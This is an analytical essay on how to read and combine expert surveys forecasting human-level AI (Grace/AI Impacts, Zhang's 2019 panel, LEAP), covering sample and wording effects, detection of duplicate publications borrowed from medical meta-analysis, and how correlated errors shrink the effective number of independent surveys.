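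The 2019 response rate overstates how many people gave forecasts, because 214 of the 524 respondents skipped the forecasting questions. After removing them and a few unusable answers, Zhang and colleagues had forecasts from 296 people, or 11% of those contacted. Respondents had fewer citations than non-respondents and were more likely to work in universities. The difference in citations probably had little effect on the forecast dates, since citation counts didn't predict forecasts of HLMI in 2016, 2019 or 2023.

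The 2019 target was easier than the others. It left out a tenth of tasks, required machines to beat only the median paid worker, and set no limit on cost. Other things being equal, an easier target should produce an earlier date, yet the 2019 date is almost the same as the dates before and after it.

The dates also come from different calculations. Grace's teams averaged everyone's probability curves. Zhang and colleagues described each person's curve by two numbers, its shape and its scale, and took the median of each. When they applied this method to the 2016 answers, the even-chance date was 2058 instead of 2061. By the same method, the forecast moved two years later between 2016 and 2019, although the table seems to show it moving one year earlier.

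Readers can also confuse the expected date with the time remaining. In 2022 AI Impacts reported that the timeline had become about eight years shorter since 2016, because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. Six years of that reduction came from the time that had passed between the surveys. The expected date had moved only two years earlier, or one year after the later recalculation.

The forecast date itself moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were fourteen months apart. Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 had earlier forecasts in 2023 and 11 had later ones, and the average shift was one year. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move.

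### Did the opinions change, or the people?

Two separate samples can give different dates even if nobody has changed their mind. In 2016, respondents with first degrees from Asia gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America gave it an even chance within 74 years. If a quarter of a sample came from the first group and the rest from the second, a simple weighted average of their answers would be 63 years. If the next sample were split evenly, the average would fall by eleven years, to 52.

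The regional difference has persisted. In the 2019 survey's regression, people with Asian first degrees gave waiting times nearly 40% shorter than those with North American ones. (The paper reports 49% because it treats a difference in logarithms as a percentage.) In 2023, people with Asian first degrees expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. Organisers can look up respondents' regions and correct for them, but not for differences they haven't thought of.

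Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a panel. They wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them to usable answers from both years. Each of these people saw the 2016 definition again and the same version of the question as before. The team believed that nobody had recontacted respondents for an AI forecast before, although Donald Michie had planned something similar over five days in 1972.

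The 49 panel members' combined date for an even chance of AI moved from 2062 to 2076, but this shift was not statistically significant. The two versions of the question also gave different results. The fresh sample's date, calculated the same way, was only two years later than the 2016 one.

| Median answer from the same people | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| *27 people who supplied years* | | |
| Years until a 10% chance of HLMI | 17 | 20 |
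| Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |
| *22 people who supplied probabilities* | | |
| Chance of HLMI within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

Among people who supplied years, the 50% date moved slightly earlier between 2016 and 2019, from about 2063 to 2059, while the 10% and 90% dates each moved six years later. Among people who supplied probabilities, the median chances fell by half or more, even though an unchanged forecast would have given slightly higher chances in 2019 because each period ended three years later.

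If nobody's views had changed, a shift as large as the second group's would appear about one time in forty. That narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance once we adjust for the team testing both groups. The test found no sign of a shift in the first group.

### How consistent were individuals?

A median can stay stable even when individual answers change a lot. Among the 27 people who supplied years, the median wait until a 90% chance of HLMI hardly changed, but the average fell from 11,315 years to 625, so at least one person must have cut their answer by more than ten thousand years. Anyone who did so may have had no settled view about a date that far away and simply typed a very large number.

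The published results don't pair each person's two answers about HLMI, so we can't calculate how closely the answers agreed. But the survey also asked about narrower milestones, and a few of those results each come from one person. One respondent was asked when AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In 2016 this person gave an even chance of this happening within 200 years, and in 2019 within five. Another respondent's estimate for a machine writing a bestselling novel went from 50 years to 70.

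A third respondent estimated the probability that machine translation would be as good as an untrained bilingual person's. In 2016 the answers were 20%, 40% and 80% for the next 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2019 they were 20%, 40% and 60%, but for the next 1, 5 and 10 years. The ten-year probability had tripled, so the respondent may have become far more optimistic, or may have had no firm forecast and entered numbers that looked reasonable. Three cases are too few to show how common this was, but they make it hard to treat each answer as a report of a stable belief.

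The milestone forecasts also give the best evidence that the sample mattered. Zhang and colleagues found that the fresh 2019 sample gave earlier dates than the 2016 sample for 13 of 18 milestones. By the same method, the panel's dates moved later for 10 of the 18. Both groups in 2019 were asked when each milestone would be achieved and made public, not just when it would become feasible, as in 2016. This stricter wording could explain why the panel's dates moved later, but not why the fresh sample's dates were earlier.

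Newcomers to the field may have been more optimistic than people who had been publishing since 2015. If so, newcomers could have kept the average forecast steady while established researchers grew more cautious. But no more than ten panel members answered about any one milestone, so the contrast could also be due to chance.

The HLMI forecasts don't settle the matter, because the fresh sample consisted of different people and was given an easier definition. Either difference could have offset a general shift towards later dates. The team could have separated the two effects by giving half of the fresh sample the 2016 definition. AI Impacts complained that the rewording made much of the 2019 data hard to compare with its own surveys.

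Panels have their own selection problem because some people drop out. Only 14% of those who replied in 2019 had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. In 2016, the 49 panel members had also expected HLMI slightly later than the full sample did, in 2062 instead of 2058. A panel can show whether its members changed their minds, but these members weren't quite typical of the group they came from.

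AI Impacts planned a larger comparison in 2022. It contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave them questions they had answered before. The published summary of the 2022 survey doesn't include results from this comparison, which could show whether the caution in the 2019 survey reflected a real change in opinion or chance in a sample of 49 people.

No panel covers the 13-year move between 2022 and 2023 either, and the organisers had expanded from two venues to six. To check whether this mattered, Grace and colleagues looked separately at people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two original conferences, and found their opinions very similar to everyone else's. The mix of people publishing at those two conferences could still have changed, but fourteen months is a short time for turnover alone to move the date by 13 years, so many researchers probably changed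 their minds.

### Every task and every occupation

In all three of Grace's surveys, including the 2023 one, respondents gave later dates for when machines could do every occupation ("full automation of labor") than for when they could do every task (HLMI). This is puzzling because an occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so full automation should be possible no later than HLMI.

| Even-chance date | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
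|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Difference in years | 77 | 104 | 69 |

Nobody knows the reason, but Grace and colleagues suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who got the occupations question had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before naming a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Some people may also have pictured more physical work in "occupations" than in "tasks", or ignored the instruction to consider what was feasible rather than what employers would adopt.

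The physical explanation seems weak, because the same pattern appears for desk work. In 2016, people with North American first degrees expected HLMI in 74 years but the automation of AI researchers in about 124. For those with Asian first degrees, the figures were 30 and 109. Together, these answers would mean that machines could do every task better than people for decades before they could do AI research. The 2023 respondents also most often named computing and mathematics jobs as the last to be automated, followed by jobs in the sciences.

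Reluctance to imagine that people will really lose their jobs could explain more of this gap, as could the effect of thinking through examples. An experiment could test the examples' effect by asking about the four occupations before the ordinary HLMI question. If the HLMI date then moved towards 2116, the examples would explain much of the gap.

As in Grace's surveys, people in 2019 gave earlier dates when asked for years than when asked for probabilities. The regression implies that the waits they predicted were about 43% shorter (the paper gives 57%, again treating a logarithm as a percentage). The effect has appeared in four surveys, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one sample.

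### What copied wording does to a series

The 2016 team based its stricter definition of HLMI on Müller and Bostrom's, and the 2019 panel and Grace's later surveys reused it. Reusing a definition makes surveys easier to compare. If a question makes people answer 20 years too early in both of two surveys, the error disappears when we subtract one date from the other. But averaging doesn't remove the error, so ten surveys with that question would still give an answer 20 years too early, however closely they agreed.

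The headline forecast depended heavily on which question the organisers chose to emphasise. If they had emphasised full automation, the 2023 headline would have been that researchers expected machines to overtake people in the next century. AI Impacts acknowledged in 2022 that its HLMI date was probably earlier than an overall estimate that included both questions would be.

Even the direction of change can depend on how the question is worded. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the full-automation date moved 26 years later. Only 97 people answered the full-automation question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so some of the 26-year shift may be noise. From 2022 to 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the full-automation date 48 years earlier. Because both dates moved in the same direction, this shift is better supported than the apparent stability between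 2016 and 2022.

In 2017 Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, asked experts in AI and robotics a question almost identical to one in the 2016 survey. The median dates were 2061 for the AI experts and 2065 for the roboticists, against 2057 for the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 when their answers were summarised in the same way. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* presents this as evidence that the results don't depend on polling machine-learning researchers in particular. That conclusion is fair, and the similar wording strengthens it because little besides the people surveyed had changed. But the agreement gives no reason to think that the question was a good one.

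### The panels and surveys of 2025 and 2026

Grace led another wave of the survey in 2024. AI Impacts announced in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but its blog still listed none in May 2026. The reanalysis of the 2023 survey that AI Impacts published in December 2024 had new charts but used the old answers. The current figures therefore come from other organisations.

LEAP's organisers wanted a fuller picture of what experts and the public believe about AI and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The experts include computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. The panel also has about 60 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and roughly 1,400 members of the public. LEAP differs from Grace's surveys in both its participants and its questions, although some of its computer scientists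 may also have received her questionnaires.

For the eighth wave of its LEAP panel survey, held from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much as human labour. Panellists first gave the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's members would agree that such a system existed. They then estimated when this would happen if it did.

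The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will recognise AGI this century. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Allowing for the 20% chance that the panel doesn't recognise AGI this century, the experts' overall chance by 2050 is half of 80%, or about 40%. Their overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057, halfway between 2050 and 2065. This is a rough estimate, since it combines medians from separate answers.

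The LEAP experts therefore seem more cautious than the conference authors surveyed in 2023, whose even-chance date was 2047. This is despite an apparently easier target, which excludes physical work and allows higher costs, and more than two further years of progress. The mix of experts or the odd form of the question may explain the difference. The target also varies within the institute's summary. A footnote describes a machine that beats "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, which is a stricter test than the 90th percentile.

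LEAP also tests consistency with a much larger group than the 49 people in 2019. In the first and eighth waves, about nine months apart, panellists predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

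Because the panel questioned the same people again, it could show the individual changes behind those small increases, which two separate samples could not. Of the participants, 15% had raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% had lowered it by more than one level, and the other 74% had stayed within one level of their first answer. That 74% may be less consistent than this suggests, because one level is a generous margin when all the averages are close to 8, and it is the difference between electricity and agriculture. The institute's summary doesn't compare the 2050 date with an earlier one, so it doesn't show whether the same people had changed their minds about AGI.

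The following wave asked the same panel new questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covering 19 May to 10 June, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The superforecasters' median was 70%. These questions cover a different subject from the AGI question, but anyone who misjudges the speed of AI progress probably made related mistakes in both waves.

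One LEAP question about 2030 asked experts to estimate what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios as the closest match to reality. The institute at first reported these shares as probabilities. Critics, including the pseudonymous blogger titotal in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, objected that the share of experts expected to choose a scenario is not the scenario's probability. An expert might feel sure that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid, and so answer 23% while giving rapid progress almost no chance. The institute accepted the point and changed its report. The AGI question avoids this error because it asks for the chance that a majority will agree, but panellists must still forecast their colleagues' verdict as well as the technology.

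*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites a more extreme example from the institute's own 2023 research. When people gave the risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it as "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. Those respondents were college graduates, not AI experts, and very small probabilities are unusually hard to judge. Researchers may be less affected by how a question is asked, but the 69-year gap between tasks and occupations shows that it affects them too.

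The earliest recent date, a median of 2030, comes from AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), a survey that the AI Futures Project has repeated for 2026. The original collected predictions from 421 volunteers between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Its definition and respondents differ from those of Grace's series and LEAP. It is also more than a year older than LEAP's eighth wave, and people who volunteer to forecast AI progress may expect more of it than most. Their short-term record doesn't settle whether the early date is right, because Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the questions about 2025 as those who expected them later.

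## How duplicate and overlapping surveys are detected

Medical reviewers have the best-developed methods for finding duplicates, because counting a trial twice can make a drug look better than it is. They often combine trials in a meta-analysis, an average that gives more weight to more precise trials. Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis*, measured how far duplicates distorted the evidence on ondansetron, a drug that prevents vomiting after surgery.

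### The ondansetron trials

While reviewing the drug, they noticed that one large trial had been published three times. They then searched three databases, reference lists and anaesthesia journals, and checked what they found against the manufacturer's list. This gave them 84 reports of randomised trials. They recorded each report's authors, patient numbers, anaesthetic, sponsor and results, and asked the authors about any reports that seemed to match.

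Nine trials accounted for 23 of the 84 reports, so 14 reports were duplicates. Anyone who took every report as a new trial would have counted 84 trials instead of 70, which is 20% too many. They would also have counted 11,980 patients given ondansetron instead of 8,645, which is 39% too many.

To measure how duplication affected the results, Tramèr and colleagues used the comparison that researchers had duplicated most often, a 4 mg injection against a placebo. They calculated the number needed to treat, which is how many patients must receive the drug to prevent vomiting in one who would otherwise have vomited. A lower number means the drug is more effective.

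| Reports combined | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|
| 16 trials published once | 9.5 |
| Original reports of 3 trials published more than once | 3.9 |
| All 19 original reports | 6.4 |
| The 19 originals and 6 duplicates | 4.9 |

The study is known for its finding of a 23% overestimate, which is the fall from 6.4 to 4.9. *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology* still cited that figure in 2026. The error looks larger as a share of patients. The share who seemed to benefit rose by nearly a third, from 15.6% (one in 6.4) to 20.4% (one in 4.9).

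The duplicates had this effect because the trials that appeared repeatedly had much better results than the others. If researchers had republished trials at random, the duplicates would mainly have made the results look more precise than they were. A list of AI surveys could become biased in the same way if people reprinted surprising forecasts more often than others.

Ondansetron was probably an unusually bad case. In *Duplicate publication of articles used in meta-analysis in Korea*, only 6.9% of the meta-analyses included duplicates. The researchers could recalculate the results of two of these. Including the duplicates raised the average effect from 2.01 to 2.14 in one and left it unchanged in the other.

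Duplicates can also be hard to recognise. Four pairs of reports on identical ondansetron trials had no author in common. Some duplicates gave different patient numbers from the original, and in one pair the proportions of men and women differed. Three reports described a different anaesthetic from the main report, but their authors confirmed that the data were the same.

Tramèr and colleagues confirmed the duplication of five trials with the authors and of a sixth with the manufacturer. A footnote in a preliminary report revealed a seventh. For the remaining two, the authors never replied, so Tramèr and colleagues inferred duplication from the identical results.

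### Studies and reports

Tramèr later helped to classify how articles overlap. *Different patterns of duplicate publication* (von Elm, Poglia and colleagues, 2004) compared 103 duplicates from anaesthesia and pain research with the main articles.

| Patients, compared with the main article | Outcomes | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 21 |
| Same, but combined from several articles | Same | 16 |
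| Same | Different | 24 |
| More | Same | 11 |
| Fewer | Same | 11 |
| Different | Different | 20 |

Only 21 of the 103 were simple reprints, like the table of Michie's results in the 1973 conference paper. Surveys can produce the other patterns too. Organisers might publish respondents' dates for human-level AI in one article and their views on regulation in another, or report early replies first and the full sample a year later. A search for matching results would miss the first case and might miss the second.

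In *Chapter 5* of the Cochrane Handbook, a standard manual for medical reviewers, Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) say that each study should be counted once, however many reports describe it. To link reports of the same study, they recommend comparing trial registration numbers, authors, sponsors, locations, treatment details, patient numbers and dates. They warn that this may take "detective work". Opinion surveys are harder to link because most have no registration number.

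They also point out that one report may describe several studies. The 1973 conference paper, for example, contained both Michie's results and a separate Delphi study. They advise reviewers to keep secondary reports, which may include useful details, such as the percentages in the 1973 table.

### Six steps for opinion surveys

There are too many pairs of forecasts to investigate them all. *Forecasting AI Progress* cites an AI Impacts estimate that about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI had been made by 2018, which would make more than 800,000 pairs. It therefore makes sense to start with quick checks and save slower ones for pairs that look suspicious.

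1. Trace each figure to its first publication. This proves that a figure is a reprint if the later publication credits the earlier one. It fails when an author gives no source or the original is lost. Copied mistakes can then help. For example, AI Impacts and *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* give the same wrong medians for the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Two compilers could have misread the same table separately, but it is more likely that one list drew on the other or that both used the same faulty source.

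2. Compare the dates, sample sizes, sampling frames, wording, answer options and distributions of answers. If people answered in different years, the surveys are not duplicates, provided the dates are right. Matching details can make a duplicate very likely but rarely prove it. Organisers often reuse questions on purpose, and people round their forecasts to the same few years. Differences can mislead as well. One summary of the 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers might give 524 respondents and another 296, depending on whether it includes people who skipped the forecasts.

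3. Look for citations between the reports. A statement that the data come from an earlier survey settles the matter. A bare citation doesn't, because authors also cite surveys that they did not reuse. The lack of a citation proves very little. Of the 23 ondansetron reports, 22 contained no cross-reference at all or cited a matching report without explaining that the patients were the same.

4. Match the respondents, using names or hashed identifiers. A hash is a code that a computer calculates from something like an email address. The same address always gives the same code, so two teams can count the people they share without exchanging names. (They need to add a secret key, or anyone with the mailing list could work out who answered.) Matching can reveal shared respondents even when the questions and results are completely different. It misses people who have changed their address, and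 it can't be done if both surveys are anonymous.

5. Ask the authors. They may know at once whether two reports use the same data, and organisers who promised anonymity can still reveal how many respondents two surveys share. But authors may forget, lose their records or not reply. Li and colleagues suggest trying a co-author if the main contact doesn't answer. It is too late to ask Michie, who died in 2007.

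6. Consult archives. An original questionnaire is better evidence of what people read than the caption to a graph, and old letters can correct published accounts. Margaret Boden, a historian of AI, wrote that John McCarthy refused to join Michie's 1972 meeting on Lake Como, but Powell found from the foundation's papers that he attended and spoke. Archives contain only what somebody kept, however. Michie's questionnaire survives, but the names of his sixty-seven respondents are still unknown.

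Even when both surveys are anonymous, we can set limits on the overlap. If 30 people answered one survey and 50 answered another, at most 30 people answered both. If only 60 people were eligible for both surveys, at least 20 must have answered both, because the 80 responses came from at most 60 people. For most conference surveys the lower limit is zero, since many more people were eligible than answered.

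Response rates allow a rough estimate between those limits. Suppose 200 people received both questionnaires and a fifth of them answered each one. If the two decisions were independent, about eight people would have answered both. The true number would probably be somewhat higher, because people who answer one survey tend to be more willing to answer another. In 2019, 24% of the people who had answered the 2016 survey replied again, compared with 20% of the authors in the new sample.

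After finding an overlap, compilers have to decide what to remove. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how its team cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65. The team removed duplicates, survey summaries, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. The last rule stops one frequent forecaster from being counted many times, but it also discards real changes of mind. The team kept the deleted entries on a separate sheet, most of them with reasons, so that others could check or reverse its decisions.

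The average date in the collection moved from 2040 to 2046, while the median stayed at 2030. We can't tell how much of that six-year shift came from removing duplicates, because the team also added predictions and corrected errors.

AI Impacts' analysis still contains one overlap. It compares dates that people gave in surveys with dates that similar people gave in public statements, but it counts Alexander Kruel's interviews as both. It therefore partly compares his interviewees' answers with themselves.

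### Three pairs of surveys

The table applies the steps to three pairs that might look like duplicates. The last pair is the survey at the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI-09) and the AGI group in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

| Check | Michie's poll and the 1973 table | Machine-learning surveys of 2016 and 2019 | AGI-09 and the later AGI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First publication | *Nature*, six months before the table | A separate paper for each survey | A separate paper for each survey |
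| Date and sample | One known poll, of 67 people in 1972 | 352 people in 2016, 524 in 2019 | 21 people in 2009, 72 in 2012–13 |
| Sampling frame | British and American computer scientists | Authors at the same two conferences, three years apart | People at the 2009 AGI conference; people at the 2012 one or its companion meeting |
| Question | Almost identical wording | New definition for the fresh sample, old one for the panel | Passing the Turing test; doing most professions as well as a typical human |
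| Results | The same, as far as the graph can be read | Even chance by 2061 and by 2060 | 2020, 2040 and 2075; 2022, 2040 and 2065 |
| Citations | The 1973 paper mentions Michie's poll | The 2019 team describes contacting the 2016 respondents again | Müller and Bostrom discuss AGI-09 as an earlier survey |
| Shared respondents | All of them, if the table is a reprint | 49 matched in the panel | Between 0 and 21 |
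| Authors and archives | Michie's form survives | The organisers matched the panel themselves | AGI-09 was not anonymous, but the later survey was |
| Verdict | Duplicate | Separate surveys, with a panel of the same people | Separate surveys, with unknown overlap |

Finding a separate set of completed questionnaires would overturn the verdict on the 1973 table, but nobody has reported any.

The 2016 and 2019 surveys are clearly not duplicates, although their even-chance dates are only a year apart. The 49 panel members' later answers are not independent evidence, but the fresh sample comes much closer to being independent. Even if all 352 people from 2016 had been in the new sampling frame and had replied at the same 24% rate, they would have supplied about 84 of the fresh sample's 524 respondents, or 16%.

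The two AGI surveys asked different questions and were more than three years apart, but a compiler who looked only at the results might well mistake one for a duplicate and delete it. Both have a median of 2040 for a 50% chance, and the AGI-09 dates are even closer to the 2022, 2040 and 2075 that Müller and Bostrom found for their four groups combined.

Both AGI surveys belong in the record, but their agreement supports 2040 less strongly than it would if they had no respondents in common. The 21 people from AGI-09 could have made up at most 29% of the later group, if all of them answered again. The organisers could narrow the possible overlap without identifying anyone's answers by comparing the 21 names from 2009 with the list of 111 people invited to the later survey, since only people on that list could have answered as part of that group.

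### Overlap between lists of surveys

Compilations can overlap as well. Two lists of AI surveys may seem to confirm each other when they mostly contain the same entries. Medical researchers have this problem with overviews, which summarise several reviews of the same trials. Pieper, Antoine and colleagues (2014), in *Systematic review finds overlapping reviews were not mentioned in every other overview*, introduced a measure of it called the corrected covered area:

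(N − r) / (rc − r)

For lists of surveys, N is the total number of entries on all the lists, including repeats, r is the number of different surveys, and c is the number of lists. The top of the fraction, N − r, is the number of repeat entries after each survey's first appearance. The bottom, rc − r, is the number of repeats there would be if every list included every survey. The result is 0% if no survey appears twice and 100% if all the lists are identical.

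Suppose three compilers list five surveys between them:

| Survey | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | |
| C | ✓ | ✓ | |
| D | ✓ | | |
| E | | | ✓ |

There are nine entries, so the corrected covered area is

(9 − 5) / (15 − 5) = 4/10 = 40%

Subtracting r matters because a survey's first appearance isn't an overlap. Pieper and colleagues give the example of two reviews that each include five studies, with none in common. The reviews fill 10 of the 20 cells in such a table, or 50%, but the corrected figure is zero.

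A single overall percentage can hide large differences between pairs of lists. In the invented example, lists 1 and 2 overlap by 75%, lists 2 and 3 by 25%, and lists 1 and 3 by 20%. Bracchiglione, Meza and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of matrix-construction assumptions on quantitative overlap assessment in overviews*, therefore recommend reporting the figure for each pair as well as the overall one.

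Pieper and colleagues called overlap above 15% very high. Bracchiglione and colleagues describe such thresholds as arbitrary, and found that the overall figure for a single overview could vary by up to 13.5 percentage points depending on how they built the table. There are few surveys of human-level AI, so even collections compiled carefully and separately would easily overlap by more than 15%.

The overlap figure depends partly on whether the calculation counts surveys that a compiler could not have included. If survey E took place after lists 1 and 2 came out, neither list could have included it. Removing those two empty cells from the denominator raises the overlap from 40% to 4/8, or 50%.

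Undetected duplicates also affect the overlap figure. If survey E turned out to be a reprint of survey D, there would be only four different surveys, and the overlap would be (9 − 4) / (12 − 4), or 62.5%. Compilers should look for duplicates before calculating the overlap. But in the seven overviews that Bracchiglione and colleagues examined closely, combining several reports of one study made little difference, perhaps because many reviewers already cite only one report per study.

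The measure also gives a survey of ten people the same weight as one of two thousand. A variant, *Weighted corrected covered area* (2025), is meant to capture how much information the reviews share. But counting shared surveys can't show whether the same people answered different surveys. Two lists with no survey in common would score zero even if the same people had answered every survey on both.

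The *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* guide, from 2014, contains twelve of the twenty entries now on AI Impacts' list and no others. Together the two lists have 32 entries, 20 of them distinct, so the formula gives an overlap of (32 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 60%. But seven of the eight entries missing from the guide are for surveys that took place after it appeared. Excluding those seven, the overlap is 12/13, or 92%. The guide therefore provides almost no independent check on AI Impacts' list.

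## How much a second survey adds when errors are shared

After compilers remove every duplicate from a list, the remaining surveys can still be wrong in the same direction for the same reasons. If we knew how strongly their errors were correlated, we could work out how many independent surveys would provide as much information.

### The average of two surveys

Suppose two surveys each give a date for human-level AI, and each date is some number of years too early or too late. Let σ (sigma) be the standard deviation of that error, a measure of its typical size, and assume it is the same for both surveys. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the two errors, which is 0 if neither error helps to predict the other and 1 if they are always identical.

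Someone who averages the two dates also averages the two errors. The variance of the average error (the square of its standard deviation) is

(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) / 4 = σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

For k independent surveys, the variance would be σ²/k. The two expressions are equal when

k = 2 / (1 + ρ)

This k is the effective number of surveys. The table shows what happens if each survey has a typical error of 10 years.

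| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average | Effective number of surveys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 years | 2 |
| 0.5 | 8.7 years | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 9.5 years | 1.11 |
| 1 | 10 years | 1 |

If the errors of the two surveys have a correlation of 0.8, the second survey reduces the typical error by about six months, compared with almost three years if the surveys were independent.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) developed the general theory in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They found that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (1991), a note in the same journal, gives an intuition for this result, which its title calls "surprising."

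A correlation of 0.8 can come from shared information, a case that Clemen (1987) analysed separately in *Combining Overlapping Information*. Suppose two forecasters each average ten equally informative facts, and eight of the ten are the same. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.8, and the average of their two dates is as good as a date based on about 11 facts, although together they know 12. The difference arises because averaging the dates gives each shared fact twice the weight of a private one, so it would be better to ask both forecasters for their facts than for their dates.

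Adding a second survey can even make the estimate worse. If the first survey's typical error is 10 years, the second's is 15, and the correlation between their errors is still 0.8, the plain average has a typical error of 11.9 years, which is worse than using the first survey alone. The best weighted average gives the second survey a negative weight. If its date is ten years later than the first survey's, the best estimate is about two years earlier than the first survey's date, because the second survey probably has the same error as the first, but larger. Nobody knows the errors of real timeline surveys well enough to apply such a correction, but the example shows why averaging every survey on a list can be a mistake.

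### Why a thousand people can count as ten

The same reasoning applies to the people within one survey. If any two respondents' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of n answers is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / n

The first part is the error that everyone shares, which stays the same however many people answer. The second part comes from individual mistakes, which cancel out as n grows. The effective number of respondents is

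n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand people count as about ten.

At a correlation of 0.1, Michie's 67 computer scientists would count as 8.8 independent people, and the 2,778 researchers who answered in 2023 would count as just under ten. The modern survey has better questions and a known sampling frame, but its size would give it very little advantage. If the correlation in Michie's group was 0.3, the 67 would count as about three people. Nobody has measured the correlation for either survey.

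A survey's confidence interval doesn't reflect this limit. Grace and colleagues explain that the interval around their 2023 forecast is narrower than the one for 2022 because the larger sample gives a more precise estimate of what the average researcher thinks. The interval doesn't measure how far the average researcher is from the truth. They also point out that averages of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate in other fields, but averaging removes only the errors that vary from person to person.

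Weak correlations between people's errors produce very strong correlations between the averages of large surveys. Suppose two surveys have 500 respondents each, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of 0.1, whether or not they answered the same survey. The two survey averages then have a correlation of 0.98, because averaging removes almost all the individual error and leaves the shared error. Adding the second survey raises the effective number of independent respondents from 9.8 to 9.9.

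A second survey with new questions and a different sampling frame could add much more. If these changes reduced the correlation between people in different surveys to 0.05, the two surveys together would count as about 13 independent people. An organiser who wants to improve on an existing survey of 500 people should therefore change the design before increasing the sample.

### The same effect in odds

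In the earlier example about whether human-level AI will arrive before 2050, one survey raised the odds from even to 3 to 1. A second, independent survey raised them to 9 to 1, while a reprint of the first left them at 3 to 1.

Most second surveys fall between these cases. Suppose that, once the first survey has said "before 2050", the second has a 0.9 chance of agreeing if the answer really is yes and a 0.7 chance of agreeing if it is no. The odds become

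3 × 0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 3.9 to 1

which is a probability of 79%, up from 75%. It would take four or five agreeing surveys of this kind to add as much as one independent survey, even if each of them added as much as the first.

Disagreement would have been far more informative than agreement. The second survey had a 0.1 chance of disagreeing if the answer was yes and a 0.3 chance if it was no, so disagreement would have cut the odds of yes by a factor of three, back to even.

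### Do experts who follow others add anything?

Philosophers have debated the same problem with expert opinion. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines a novice who must choose between two rival experts and is tempted to side with the one who has more supporters. His counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

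This follows from the odds calculation. If a follower would always agree with the guru, the two probabilities of agreement are both 1, and they cancel. They also cancel if the follower agrees only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the percentage is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector". A second expert adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. The survey in the example adds a little, because its probability of agreeing is 0.9 if the first is right and 0.7 if the first is wrong.

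Goldman describes two ways for an expert to pass the test. The expert can reach the conclusion by a separate route, as a second eyewitness does, or can listen to the first expert's reasons, look for objections and find that the objections fail.

David Coady replied in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman's principle is not generally true, that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples are unconvincing. Jennifer Lackey has also criticised the principle, and both she and Coady hold that experts who depend on others can still use their own judgement. A family doctor who accepts a specialist's diagnosis, for example, has chosen to trust that specialist and would probably have objected if the diagnosis had made no sense. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, by Alves and Posselt, surveys the dispute.

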